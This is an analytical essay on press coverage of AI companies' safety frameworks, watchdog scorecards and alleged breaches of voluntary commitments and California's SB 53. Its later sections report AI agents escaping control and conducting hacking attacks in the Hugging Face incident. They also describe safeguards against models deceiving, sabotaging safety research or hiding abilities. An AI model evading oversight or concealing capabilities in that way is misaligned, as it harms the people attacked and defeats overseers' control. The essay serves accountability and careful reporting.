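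The companies reply that they never presented these documents as permanent. In 2023 OpenAI called the first Preparedness Framework a "living document" and set out how staff could propose changes. This is a good answer to a charge of deception. Fixed frameworks would also be worse, because the companies wrote them with little evidence about the models they would later build. But readers could reasonably expect changes to follow from new evidence about risk. OpenAI explained the removal of persuasion in those terms, rightly or wrongly. Kaplan's explanation for version 3.0 was mainly about competitors, although the companies already had competitors in 2023.

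The timing of the revisions partly supports the critics. Anthropic narrowed its security rule just before a model triggered it, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's 2025 revision came right before the release of its model o3. But timing alone is weak evidence of motive, because companies that release models every few months will often revise their frameworks shortly before a launch. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, but does not claim a causal link.

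Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, anyone proposing a change to its safety framework had to submit the evidence for and against it to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI published its reasons for the 2025 revision but not the case against it, which could have shown outsiders whether its own staff thought the changes would increase risk.

Anthropic's claim that pausing alone would not reduce risk is harder to assess, because it depends on the danger. If the danger is that a company's own model escapes its control, the company can remove it by not building the model, whatever rivals do. The claim is much stronger if several rivals are about to build equally dangerous models, because a pause would then delay the harm only briefly and the careful company may lose its influence.

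It also fits poorly with the company's "Race to the Top" strategy, in which Amodei expects other companies to copy responsible practices. The frameworks contain some evidence that they do. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's updated RSP, and that Meta's framework had informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing risks. If companies copy each other's reports, they might also copy a promise to pause. Amodei could answer that a company gives up far more by pausing than by publishing a report, and that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, while a company that pauses may lose its lead.

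On 30 November 2026, nine months after version 3.0, Anthropic suspended the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report. Amodei said that the delay was proactive and that no incident had caused it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Neither report mentions that in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, which readers needed to know to understand that the company was now acting at its own discretion.

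The pause is evidence against the view that Anthropic dropped the promise because it would never stop for safety, but it doesn't replace the promise. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He believes AI can be built safely and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under the original RSP, Anthropic was supposed to pause if it failed to meet a written requirement, even if its chief executive remained confident.

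## Watchdog groups and scorecards as sources

Few reporters have time to compare every version of every lab's safety framework, so they often rely on watchdog groups, non-profits that track AI companies and publish their findings. Some compile dossiers on a single company or log changes to policies. Others award grades, which fit easily into a headline but are harder to check than a policy change. Many watchdog groups also campaign for stricter rules on AI, so a reporter who uses their work is often using material from one side of the debate over those rules.

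### What The OpenAI Files added

On 18 June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files*, a website with findings on OpenAI's planned restructuring, its transparency and safety, conflicts of interest, and Sam Altman's integrity. The site runs to more than 50 pages and 10,000 words. According to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*, Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, had spent about a year collecting public information on OpenAI and a month working on the report.

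The two groups drew on corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and press reports. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that media outlets had already published much of this material. For example, The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists among its findings the threats to vested equity, which Vox had exposed thirteen months earlier. The groups' main contribution was to put the record in one place and use it to argue against the restructuring, which they said could remove the limits on investors' profits and weaken the non-profit's control.

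That press release calls the Files an "investigative report" with evidence from over 200 sources, including "testimonies from dozens of ex-employees". Fortune's and The Verge's descriptions of the sources suggest that most of these former employees had already spoken in public or to other reporters, though a reader could take the press release to mean that the groups had interviewed dozens of people.

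The Verge presented the OpenAI Files site as a guide to public information. TechCrunch called it an "archival project", but first argued in its own voice that if AI that can automate most work is only years away, humanity deserves a say in who builds it. NASCUS's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI* reposted that opening. Fortune focused on Altman and asked OpenAI for comment, without success. The Decoder's *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development* (2025) said that the site "compiles internal documents", which makes it sound like a leak. Some of the material had once been internal, but The Verge's description is better. Republic World's *OpenAI Files Reveal Power Struggles, Investor Pressure, and Broken Promises* (2025) noted the site's length and used OpenAI's ChatGPT to summarise it for readers.

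### Trackers

The Midas Project also runs Watchtower, which monitors AI companies' policies. In 2025, the group noticed that the White House commitments were missing from Anthropic's website. A record of a changed page is some of the best material a watchdog can offer, but the group's interpretation of the change needs more care. In February 2026, for instance, the group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread its framework.

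The Midas Project has also kept a record of the Seoul commitments, under which signatories had to publish a safety framework by early 2025. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) signed, but the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that neither had published a framework by June 2026.

AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates leading companies' efforts to avert catastrophic risks from AI. Its last listed update was on 15 September 2025, five months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A reporter who consulted it after that without checking the date could have written that the promise was still in force.

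### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is the most widely reported scorecard. Its fourth edition (July 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing.

The institute's staff collect evidence on each indicator and give it to seven outside experts, who assign each company a letter grade for every domain they review. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades within each domain. It sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer can ignore an indicator that another treats as decisive. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so a company's openness about its products counts as much as its plans for preventing catastrophe.

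The institute turns the final number back into a letter by rounding down, and this matters more than one might expect.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | No |
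| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Rounding down is a normal way to use grade boundaries. But if the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, six of the nine companies would have received higher grades, and reporters could not have written that no lab beat a C+. The institute also made an error, giving OpenAI a C in the table and a C+ in the text. OpenAI missed the C+ by 0.02. If all seven experts graded a domain, one of them could raise a company's overall score by about 0.007 (0.3 ÷ 7 ÷ 6) by moving it up one step there, so three such changes would have given OpenAI a C+.

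The reviewers see company documents, benchmark results, research by other watchdogs and reports from "credible media outlets". The institute prefers primary sources but says investigative journalism was important because it revealed practices companies had not disclosed. The institute cannot verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

Companies can lose marks for not answering the survey that the institute sent them in April 2026, because answering it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. They also lose the chance to supply evidence for other domains. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, used the survey to share details of whistleblowing policies that they had not published in full. The five companies that answered took the top five places. This may be because companies that take safety seriously are more willing to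 answer, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the first edition for which it sent no reply. The missing reply can't explain all of that fall, since reviewers also cited reports that xAI's chatbot had generated sexual images of minors. The institute concedes that it is hard to tell whether a company is secretive or careless.

Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The call is a political position, and a company could reject it while still testing its models carefully.

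In a statement to Axios, Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story, carried a similar objection but swapped the rankings of two companies with open models, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

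eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gave readers a useful warning that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. By contrast, Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts. The experts had ranked it first of nine with a C+.

### From the index to public radio

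On 7 July 2026 WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols, according to "a new third-party review", the AI Safety Index. The item names the institute behind the index in its second sentence, but the institute is missing from the summary that Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) supplies to search engines and social media. The guest was Ina Fried, a correspondent for Axios, which covered the index the same day, so listeners heard about the review from a reporter rather than from anyone who had worked on it.

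The criticism broadened as it was repeated. In the detailed results, the institute attributes to one reviewer the view that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". In its key findings, it attributes the same words to "reviewers" and applies them to weakened pledges at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios then attributed the criticism to "the panel". Axios and WBUR both quote "moving the goalposts", where the institute's text has "moving goalpost", which suggests that the WBUR radio item took its wording from Axios. WBUR's "quietly" poorly describes the best-known case, because Anthropic's chief scientist had explained the change in an interview with TIME.

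The institute claims that all four companies weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. It is right about Anthropic, but its case against OpenAI is weaker because it rests on the clause about competitors, which does not cancel OpenAI's separate rule on halting development.

### Two ways to grade OpenAI

In autumn 2026, *OpenAI Report Card* assessed whether OpenAI had kept to the terms on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware had let it restructure a year before. The criteria come from the law and a signed memorandum, so readers can easily check parts of the grading, such as board membership, but whether OpenAI met the intent of the requirements is open to argument. The memorandum gave OpenAI's non-profit a year to appoint one more director who did not also sit on the company's board. The non-profit appointed Paul Christiano,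 an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent", because nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards.

The card draws on court filings, press articles, other campaigners' statements and its writers' own letter to California's attorney general. It counts missing evidence against OpenAI, noting that the company "has yet to show" that it has carried out the reforms it called for after the Hugging Face attack.

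The entry on safety contains a serious error. Its summary says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring and has dissolved four safety teams "since then". The longer explanation underneath says the four closures took roughly two years. OpenAI broke up the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024, before the October 2025 restructuring, so at most two of the four closures can have followed it. The scorecard's source for the number is a careers blog.

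Academic scorers can make this kind of mistake easier to catch. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores OpenAI's disclosures one question at a time and prints the evidence beside each score. The first question is how the company acquired its training data. OpenAI had said that it used public information, information from partners and material from users and trainers, and it scored zero. A reader who finds that harsh can check the score against the evidence.

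Academics have also scored compliance with the White House commitments, which sixteen companies had made by July 2024. The promise to protect model weights is especially hard to score because companies rarely disclose how they protect them. The Future of Life Institute left spending on this kind of security out of its index for that reason. If scorers include weight security but give no points for undisclosed measures, a company with excellent but secret security gets the same score as one with none.

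### Circular sourcing

Circular sourcing happens when the press reports a claim from a source that took it from the press. A newspaper publishes an allegation from anonymous employees, and a watchdog includes it in a dossier. Another newspaper then reports that the dossier has raised concerns about the company. The allegation now appears in three publications, but the last two add no new witnesses or documents.

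*The OpenAI Files* shows how this can happen even when a reporter is careful. Nolan told readers that much of the material was old. But the dossier was compiled largely from journalism, and the Fortune article relied on Karen Hao's earlier reporting, in The Atlantic and in a book about OpenAI, to illustrate its contents. The article gave the allegations more publicity but added no evidence for them.

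Krishan's headline about a missile strike on an Iranian girls' school is another example. The Washington Post had first reported a link between Anthropic's technology and the strike, which killed around 120 girls. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticised Anthropic's military work, and the institute mentioned the reported link. Krishan then made the link the headline of an article about the index. He credited the Post, so readers could trace the claim, and included Dario Amodei's statement that he did not know how the military had used the system. But the reviewers had found nothing new about the strike, so a reporter who cited Anthropic's grade as further evidence of the link would be counting the Post's report twice.

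Scorecards also share evidence. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings. It also used AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research, adding newer work. This saves effort, and the institute discloses it, but agreement between two of these ratings is weaker evidence than agreement between groups that each did their own research.

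A reporter can avoid circular sourcing by tracing a claim to whoever first saw the evidence. This is simple for the Report Card's claim that OpenAI changed its mission, because the card cites Fortune and the change is in a public tax return. It is much harder for the allegation that OpenAI withheld compute from its Superalignment team, because Fortune's original sources were anonymous and the claim is no easier to check when dossiers repeat it.

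### Evidence from campaigners

Critics of this coverage can argue that campaigning groups choose what to look for and which findings to emphasise. The Future of Life Institute says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure", and in early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. The Midas Project says its work includes efforts to "counter corporate propaganda". In the release for the Files, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members". That is a claim about his intentions, which a compilation of documents can rarely prove.

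The choice of reviewers matters too. The institute calls its panel independent and says it looked for experts without conflicts of interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) repeated the description "independent panel of experts" when it covered the previous edition. The panel is independent of the companies but not a neutral sample of expert opinion. Axios reported that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A panel with more sceptics might have given much better grades for existential safety, where no company got more than a D+.

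The groups can reply that their evidence is public, so their motives matter less than whether the documents support their claims. This is a strong defence of a log of policy changes, and it also works for individual claims in a dossier. Readers of the Report Card can find its error about the four teams from the page itself, and a company can show that a quotation is wrong or out of context.

But checking every line would not reveal what a group had left out. *The OpenAI Files* and the Report Card each cover one company, so a reader can't tell from them whether OpenAI behaves worse than its competitors. The AI Safety Index does allow comparisons, but the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Outsiders can read the evidence the reviewers received and some of their comments, but can't tell whether one harsh reviewer lowered OpenAI's overall grade to a C+.

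## What it takes to show that a commitment was broken

An allegation that a company broke a commitment needs the same support whether it comes from an employee, a reporter or a watchdog group. A careful report has to answer five questions, and coverage of AI labs has fallen short on each of them.

1. What exactly did the company promise, and who made the promise? Semafor's version of Anthropic's promise to pause required certainty that its AI would be safe, so a reporter who relied on it could mistake any doubt about safety for a breach.
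2. Was the promise in force on the day in question? Anthropic narrowed a security rule shortly before it launched Claude Opus 4. Anyone who judged the launch by the older text would be applying a rule that Anthropic had already replaced.
3. What would keeping the promise have looked like? The Washington Post could establish that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in one week, but not that this broke a promise to test "rigorously".
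4. What did the company do? Fortune's six sources described a shortage of compute on OpenAI's Superalignment team, but Fortune cited no budget document that would show its size.
5. What is the company's answer? TechCrunch's first report on Anthropic's missing White House commitments lacked the company's answer, which was that it still stood by them.

Reporters usually struggle to show that a company broke a voluntary promise. Companies leave the terms vague, so it's unclear what counts as keeping the promise, and nobody can make them hand over records that would show what they did. A law can help with both problems.

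### The duties in SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Brookings, a think tank, describes it as the first enforceable regulatory framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a large developer must follow its own published safety framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with that framework.

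A company can break the rule requiring it to follow its published framework without breaking the rule against false statements, and vice versa. If it skips a step in the framework and admits it, it has broken the first rule but has not lied. Legislators also exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A company that sincerely misread its own framework might therefore break the first rule without breaking the second.

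The law also requires developers to publish the results of the catastrophic risk assessments they do under their frameworks. They can meet this requirement with a system card. The law firm ZwillGen notes that developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

"Catastrophic" has a narrow meaning here. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, summarises it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

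The maximum penalty is now $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project points out that the law requires little, since each company writes its own safety plan and may change it.

### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman announced that it was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, as Fortune (2026) reported that day. OpenAI was more cautious in the model's system card, where it said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but was treating it as High, "activating the associated safeguards".

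Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that, according to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put one set of those safeguards in place before deployment. The framework requires protections against misalignment for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

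OpenAI did not claim that it had, but answered that the framework did not require them for this model. It said they were needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability. Whether the allegation is correct therefore depends on what the framework means and how autonomous the model was.

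OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. This is a weak defence because the clarification came out with the model it excused. If a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on release day, the framework does not constrain it much. SB 53 would have let OpenAI amend the framework and publish its reasons, but OpenAI presented the clarification as an explanation of the existing rule.

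Nolan quotes Nathan Calvin, who wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Nolan introduces the comment by saying that "some safety researchers" disagreed with OpenAI, but Calvin is general counsel of Encode, a small policy non-profit. Encode worked on SB 53, and Fortune (2025) had reported Calvin's accusation that OpenAI used intimidation to undermine the bill, a dispute Nolan's article does not mention. Calvin was not disinterested, but he may still be right about the wording, which anyone can read.

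The evidence on autonomy is also incomplete. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That result is a good reason for doubt, though a model can lead a ranking without reaching OpenAI's threshold.

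OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It assumed the model was dangerous and applied stricter rules when it lacked definitive evidence on cybersecurity, but when it lacked a definitive test of autonomy, it assumed the model was not autonomous enough to need the extra safeguards. OpenAI could answer that its substitute tests gave it evidence for the second assumption, but outsiders would need the results and the threshold to judge that.

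The relevant dates and documents are less clear than the February coverage suggests. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) described the rule as covering "large-scale internal deployment". If so, the important date is when OpenAI's staff began using the model widely, which may have been before the public release. Nolan treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, but Fortune later described a different document, published only in May, as the one the law requires. Anyone trying to prove a violation in February would first have to establish which text counted as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 at the time.

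### Astra and the missing risk tiers

The document published in May is the Frontier Governance Framework. On 14 September 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by not following the framework. The claim concerns the releases of a GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

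In the framework, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier would come with particular safeguards. Forlini reported that the system cards for the three releases had no sections for these categories and did not mention the tiers. OpenAI had instead published assessments under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity.

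The framework was in force before all three releases, and some evidence suggests that its terms did not change around Astra's launch on 3 September. ConductAtlas compared copies of the framework's web page from 2 and 4 September and found that OpenAI had only swapped links to other articles. But the framework itself is a separate file, so this comparison does not prove that its terms stayed the same.

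OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53, and pointed to the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI seems to mean that results under this older framework also satisfy the newer one. That is plausible for cyberattacks and weapons, which both documents cover, but much less plausible for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk, according to the Midas Project. In the statement as Fortune quotes it, OpenAI does not name any tier it assigned or say where to find one.

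Forlini writes in one place that OpenAI "has not assigned" tiers and in another that it has not published them. Outsiders can establish only the second claim, because OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately. A promise to assign tiers also doesn't necessarily include a promise to publish them.

Even so, private tiers would not fully rebut the allegation, because SB 53 separately requires developers to publish the results of catastrophic risk assessments made under the framework. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it apparently had to publish the results, subject to redactions. If it did not make that assessment, it broke its commitment. OpenAI's best reply would be to point to a passage in the system card that assesses loss of control under another name.

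The complaint about manipulation is weaker. Manipulation is not one of the law's catastrophic risks, and OpenAI wrote the framework partly to meet European rules, so it could argue that a missing manipulation tier does not concern California. For loss of control, though, it seems more likely than not that OpenAI failed to follow its framework.

### What the California authorities have done

By early December 2026 California had announced no finding on either allegation. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

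The office did act on a related matter, the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* sensibly noted that a subpoena did not mean investigators had found a violation.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the same two grounds. The suit therefore overlaps with the Midas Project's claims but is not a verdict on them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public by claiming that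 it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Under these older, broader laws, the state may not have to prove that a particular clause of a framework bound OpenAI.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the complaint reports this accurately, it is strong evidence that the controls often failed, but it does not by itself show that OpenAI knew its public assurances were false. The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Ignoring signs is a different accusation from missing them, and internal alerts and messages could help show which is right.

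These are one side's claims, and The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested them. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). That reply mainly concerns what OpenAI did after the attack and does not directly address whether its earlier assurances were accurate.

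The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI is cooperating. CBS News's *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the company said after the subpoena that it looked forward to giving the state information. But according to the complaint, quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), OpenAI supplied little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If Bonta is right, even a state with subpoena power still lacks the records it needs to establish what OpenAI did.

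### Headlines for partial proof

Reporters usually publish before anyone has all this evidence, so they hedge. Nolan's February article seems to have first appeared under a stronger headline, *OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law*, which is preserved on the aggregator AllMind. Fortune changed the headline that day to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim, and moved the company's denial higher in the story.

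The correction was justified. "Appears to have violated" suggests that the reporter has weighed the evidence and leans towards finding a violation, but the article described an unresolved argument about wording. The first sentence still has "may have violated", which is acceptable because the next sentences explain the dispute.

Fortune's September headline combined "may have violated" with "AI watchdog says". The Midas Project had claimed that OpenAI did break the law, so the headline attributed Fortune's caution to the group. The headline was also weaker than the article, which stated without attribution that the system cards contained no tiers. Any reader could check this. A headline about the missing tiers would have been more informative and needed no hedge.

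Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian rewrite, made the fact that the system cards lacked the sections sound less certain by putting it in the conditional mood, which Romanian journalists use for unconfirmed claims. It also reported that OpenAI disputed the Midas Project's interpretation, but the statement it quoted said only that the company took safety seriously and shared its findings.

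"Sources say" can mean anything from one person repeating office gossip to several people who attended the same meeting. The phrase is appropriate in Fortune's report on the compute pledge because Kahn told readers how many sources there were and why they were anonymous. Without those details, readers can't tell how strong the evidence is.

Even a precise number can change meaning as people repeat it. The complaint describes more than 80 losses of control during testing. The Vanguard USA quotes the attorney general's office as calling the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". An agent can escape its limits in a test without attacking anyone, so the second description sounds more serious than the first.

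### The main cases compared

The five questions give different results for the best-known allegations. A breach is "shown" here if documents or an admission settle it, "probable" if the evidence favours a breach but leaves a gap, and "disputed" if the public evidence cannot settle a disagreement over the facts or the meaning of the promise. Conduct labelled "not a breach" may still deserve criticism.

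| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India before the joint safety board approves it | Shown | Microsoft admits it, and the procedure required review before first release. OpenAI's share of the blame is unclear |
| Mistral and Z.ai publish no safety framework | Shown | Both signed the Seoul commitments, which set a deadline of early 2025, and neither had published one by June 2026 |
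| OpenAI withholds compute from the Superalignment team | Probable, if the pledge was to the team | Two sets of sources describe a large shortfall, but OpenAI says the pledge was company-wide, and it runs until July 2027 |
| OpenAI publishes no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra | Probable for loss of control | The tiers are missing and OpenAI has identified no substitute, but it may have assigned them privately |
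| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards | Disputed | The parties disagree about the framework's wording and the model's autonomy |
| OpenAI tests GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in one week | Disputed | OpenAI confirms the week, but "rigorous" testing has no agreed minimum |
| OpenAI allows only days for testing in 2025 | Disputed | OpenAI had promised more time after GPT-4o, but gave no figure and says automation makes shorter tests sufficient |
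| OpenAI misleads the public about control of its experiments | Disputed | California alleges it, and no court has ruled |
| Anthropic narrows a security rule before launching Claude Opus 4 | Not a breach | The new text applied by the time of the launch |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Not a breach | It withdrew the promise, and no report shows that the conditions for a pause had already been met |
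| Anthropic's White House commitments disappear from its website | Not a breach | Anthropic deleted a description of the promises, said it still held to them and restored the text |
| Google removes its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Not a breach | The reports show a change of policy, not a forbidden project begun while the pledge stood |

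## How coverage differs from lab to lab

Most of the best-known allegations about broken safety promises concern OpenAI. It may behave worse than its competitors, or reporters may watch it more closely. One way to find out is to compare how the press treated labs that did roughly the same thing.

### Missing and late model cards

In 2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI all released products without the model card or system card that usually comes with them. According to TIME, OpenAI published the safety report for Deep Research, its research tool, 22 days after the February launch, and Google published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model on 25 March. OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April (Willison, *GPT-4.1*, 2025), and xAI presented Grok 4 on 9 July (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025).

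| Product | Safety document | Delay | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | System card | 22 days | It had done "rigorous safety testing" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Model card, expanded on 28 April | 22 days | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | None planned | None planned | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Model card dated 20 August | 42 days, going by that date | xAI did not answer Fortune's questions |

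OpenAI's Deep Research and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are the most comparable cases, and Google got the worse press. Fortune ran a headline about Gemini's missing model card on 9 April (Nolan and Kahn (2025), *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*) and another about the card's thin content on 17 April (Kahn and Nolan (2025), *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The first article gave Deep Research one sentence, and the second gave GPT-4.1 part of a paragraph near the end. This doesn't show that Fortune was lenient toward OpenAI, because it published a separate article on OpenAI's revised safety framework that same week.

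Reporters also had more material on Google. Nolan and Kahn list three sets of promises the company had made about publishing safety information, to the White House, at the Seoul summit and under a code of conduct agreed by the G7 group of rich democracies. Google's explanation was also weak. Its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that the model had no card because it was an experimental release, but TIME points out that Google had already offered it to hundreds of millions of free users.

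OpenAI had a better explanation for releasing GPT-4.1 without a report, because the White House commitments cover only models more powerful than the best available. OpenAI said that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. o3 and o4-mini came out two days after GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available and, by Google's account, led the common benchmarks, so the commitments probably did not require a report. Users still had reason to want one. Kahn and Nolan note that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and that tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would withhold a model. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had reached that level.

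Safety researchers criticised Meta's model card for Llama 4, which was about as short as Google's. Fortune mentioned this in three articles about Google. A missing document is easier to report on than a thin one, because a reporter has to read the thin one and explain what it should have contained.

### Grok 4

Willison (2025) pointed out within days of the launch that Grok 4 had no model card. Fortune ran an article about this on 17 July, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, so it had promised less than Google. The Fortune headline also compared the company's conduct with Musk's old warning that AI was more "dangerous than nukes". A founder's warnings can evidently attract scrutiny much as a formal promise does.

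Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI later published some in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the two versions of Grok 4 answered 60 and 71 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 22 percent for human experts. xAI had installed filters against requests for help with biological weapons. But the card describes the versions "now available" to customers, so it doesn't establish which safeguards were in place in July.

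TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4, but the Grok 4 model card is dated 20 August. Either TIME missed the card or xAI put it online later than its date suggests.

Much of the criticism came from xAI's competitors. Nolan quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the missing report "reckless". Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, quotes a critic who had hesitated to comment because they worked for a competitor, but who said "it's not about competition". Where the critics worked doesn't affect the main charge, since anyone could check it by looking for the report. It matters more for Marks's claim that other major labs followed better practices, which was generous so soon after Google's and OpenAI's own delays.

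### The letter from British parliamentarians

The Gemini story returned to the news on 29 August 2025, when 60 UK parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter and gave it exclusively to TIME before publication. Fortune covered it the same day in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), as did the regulatory trade publication MLex in *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*.

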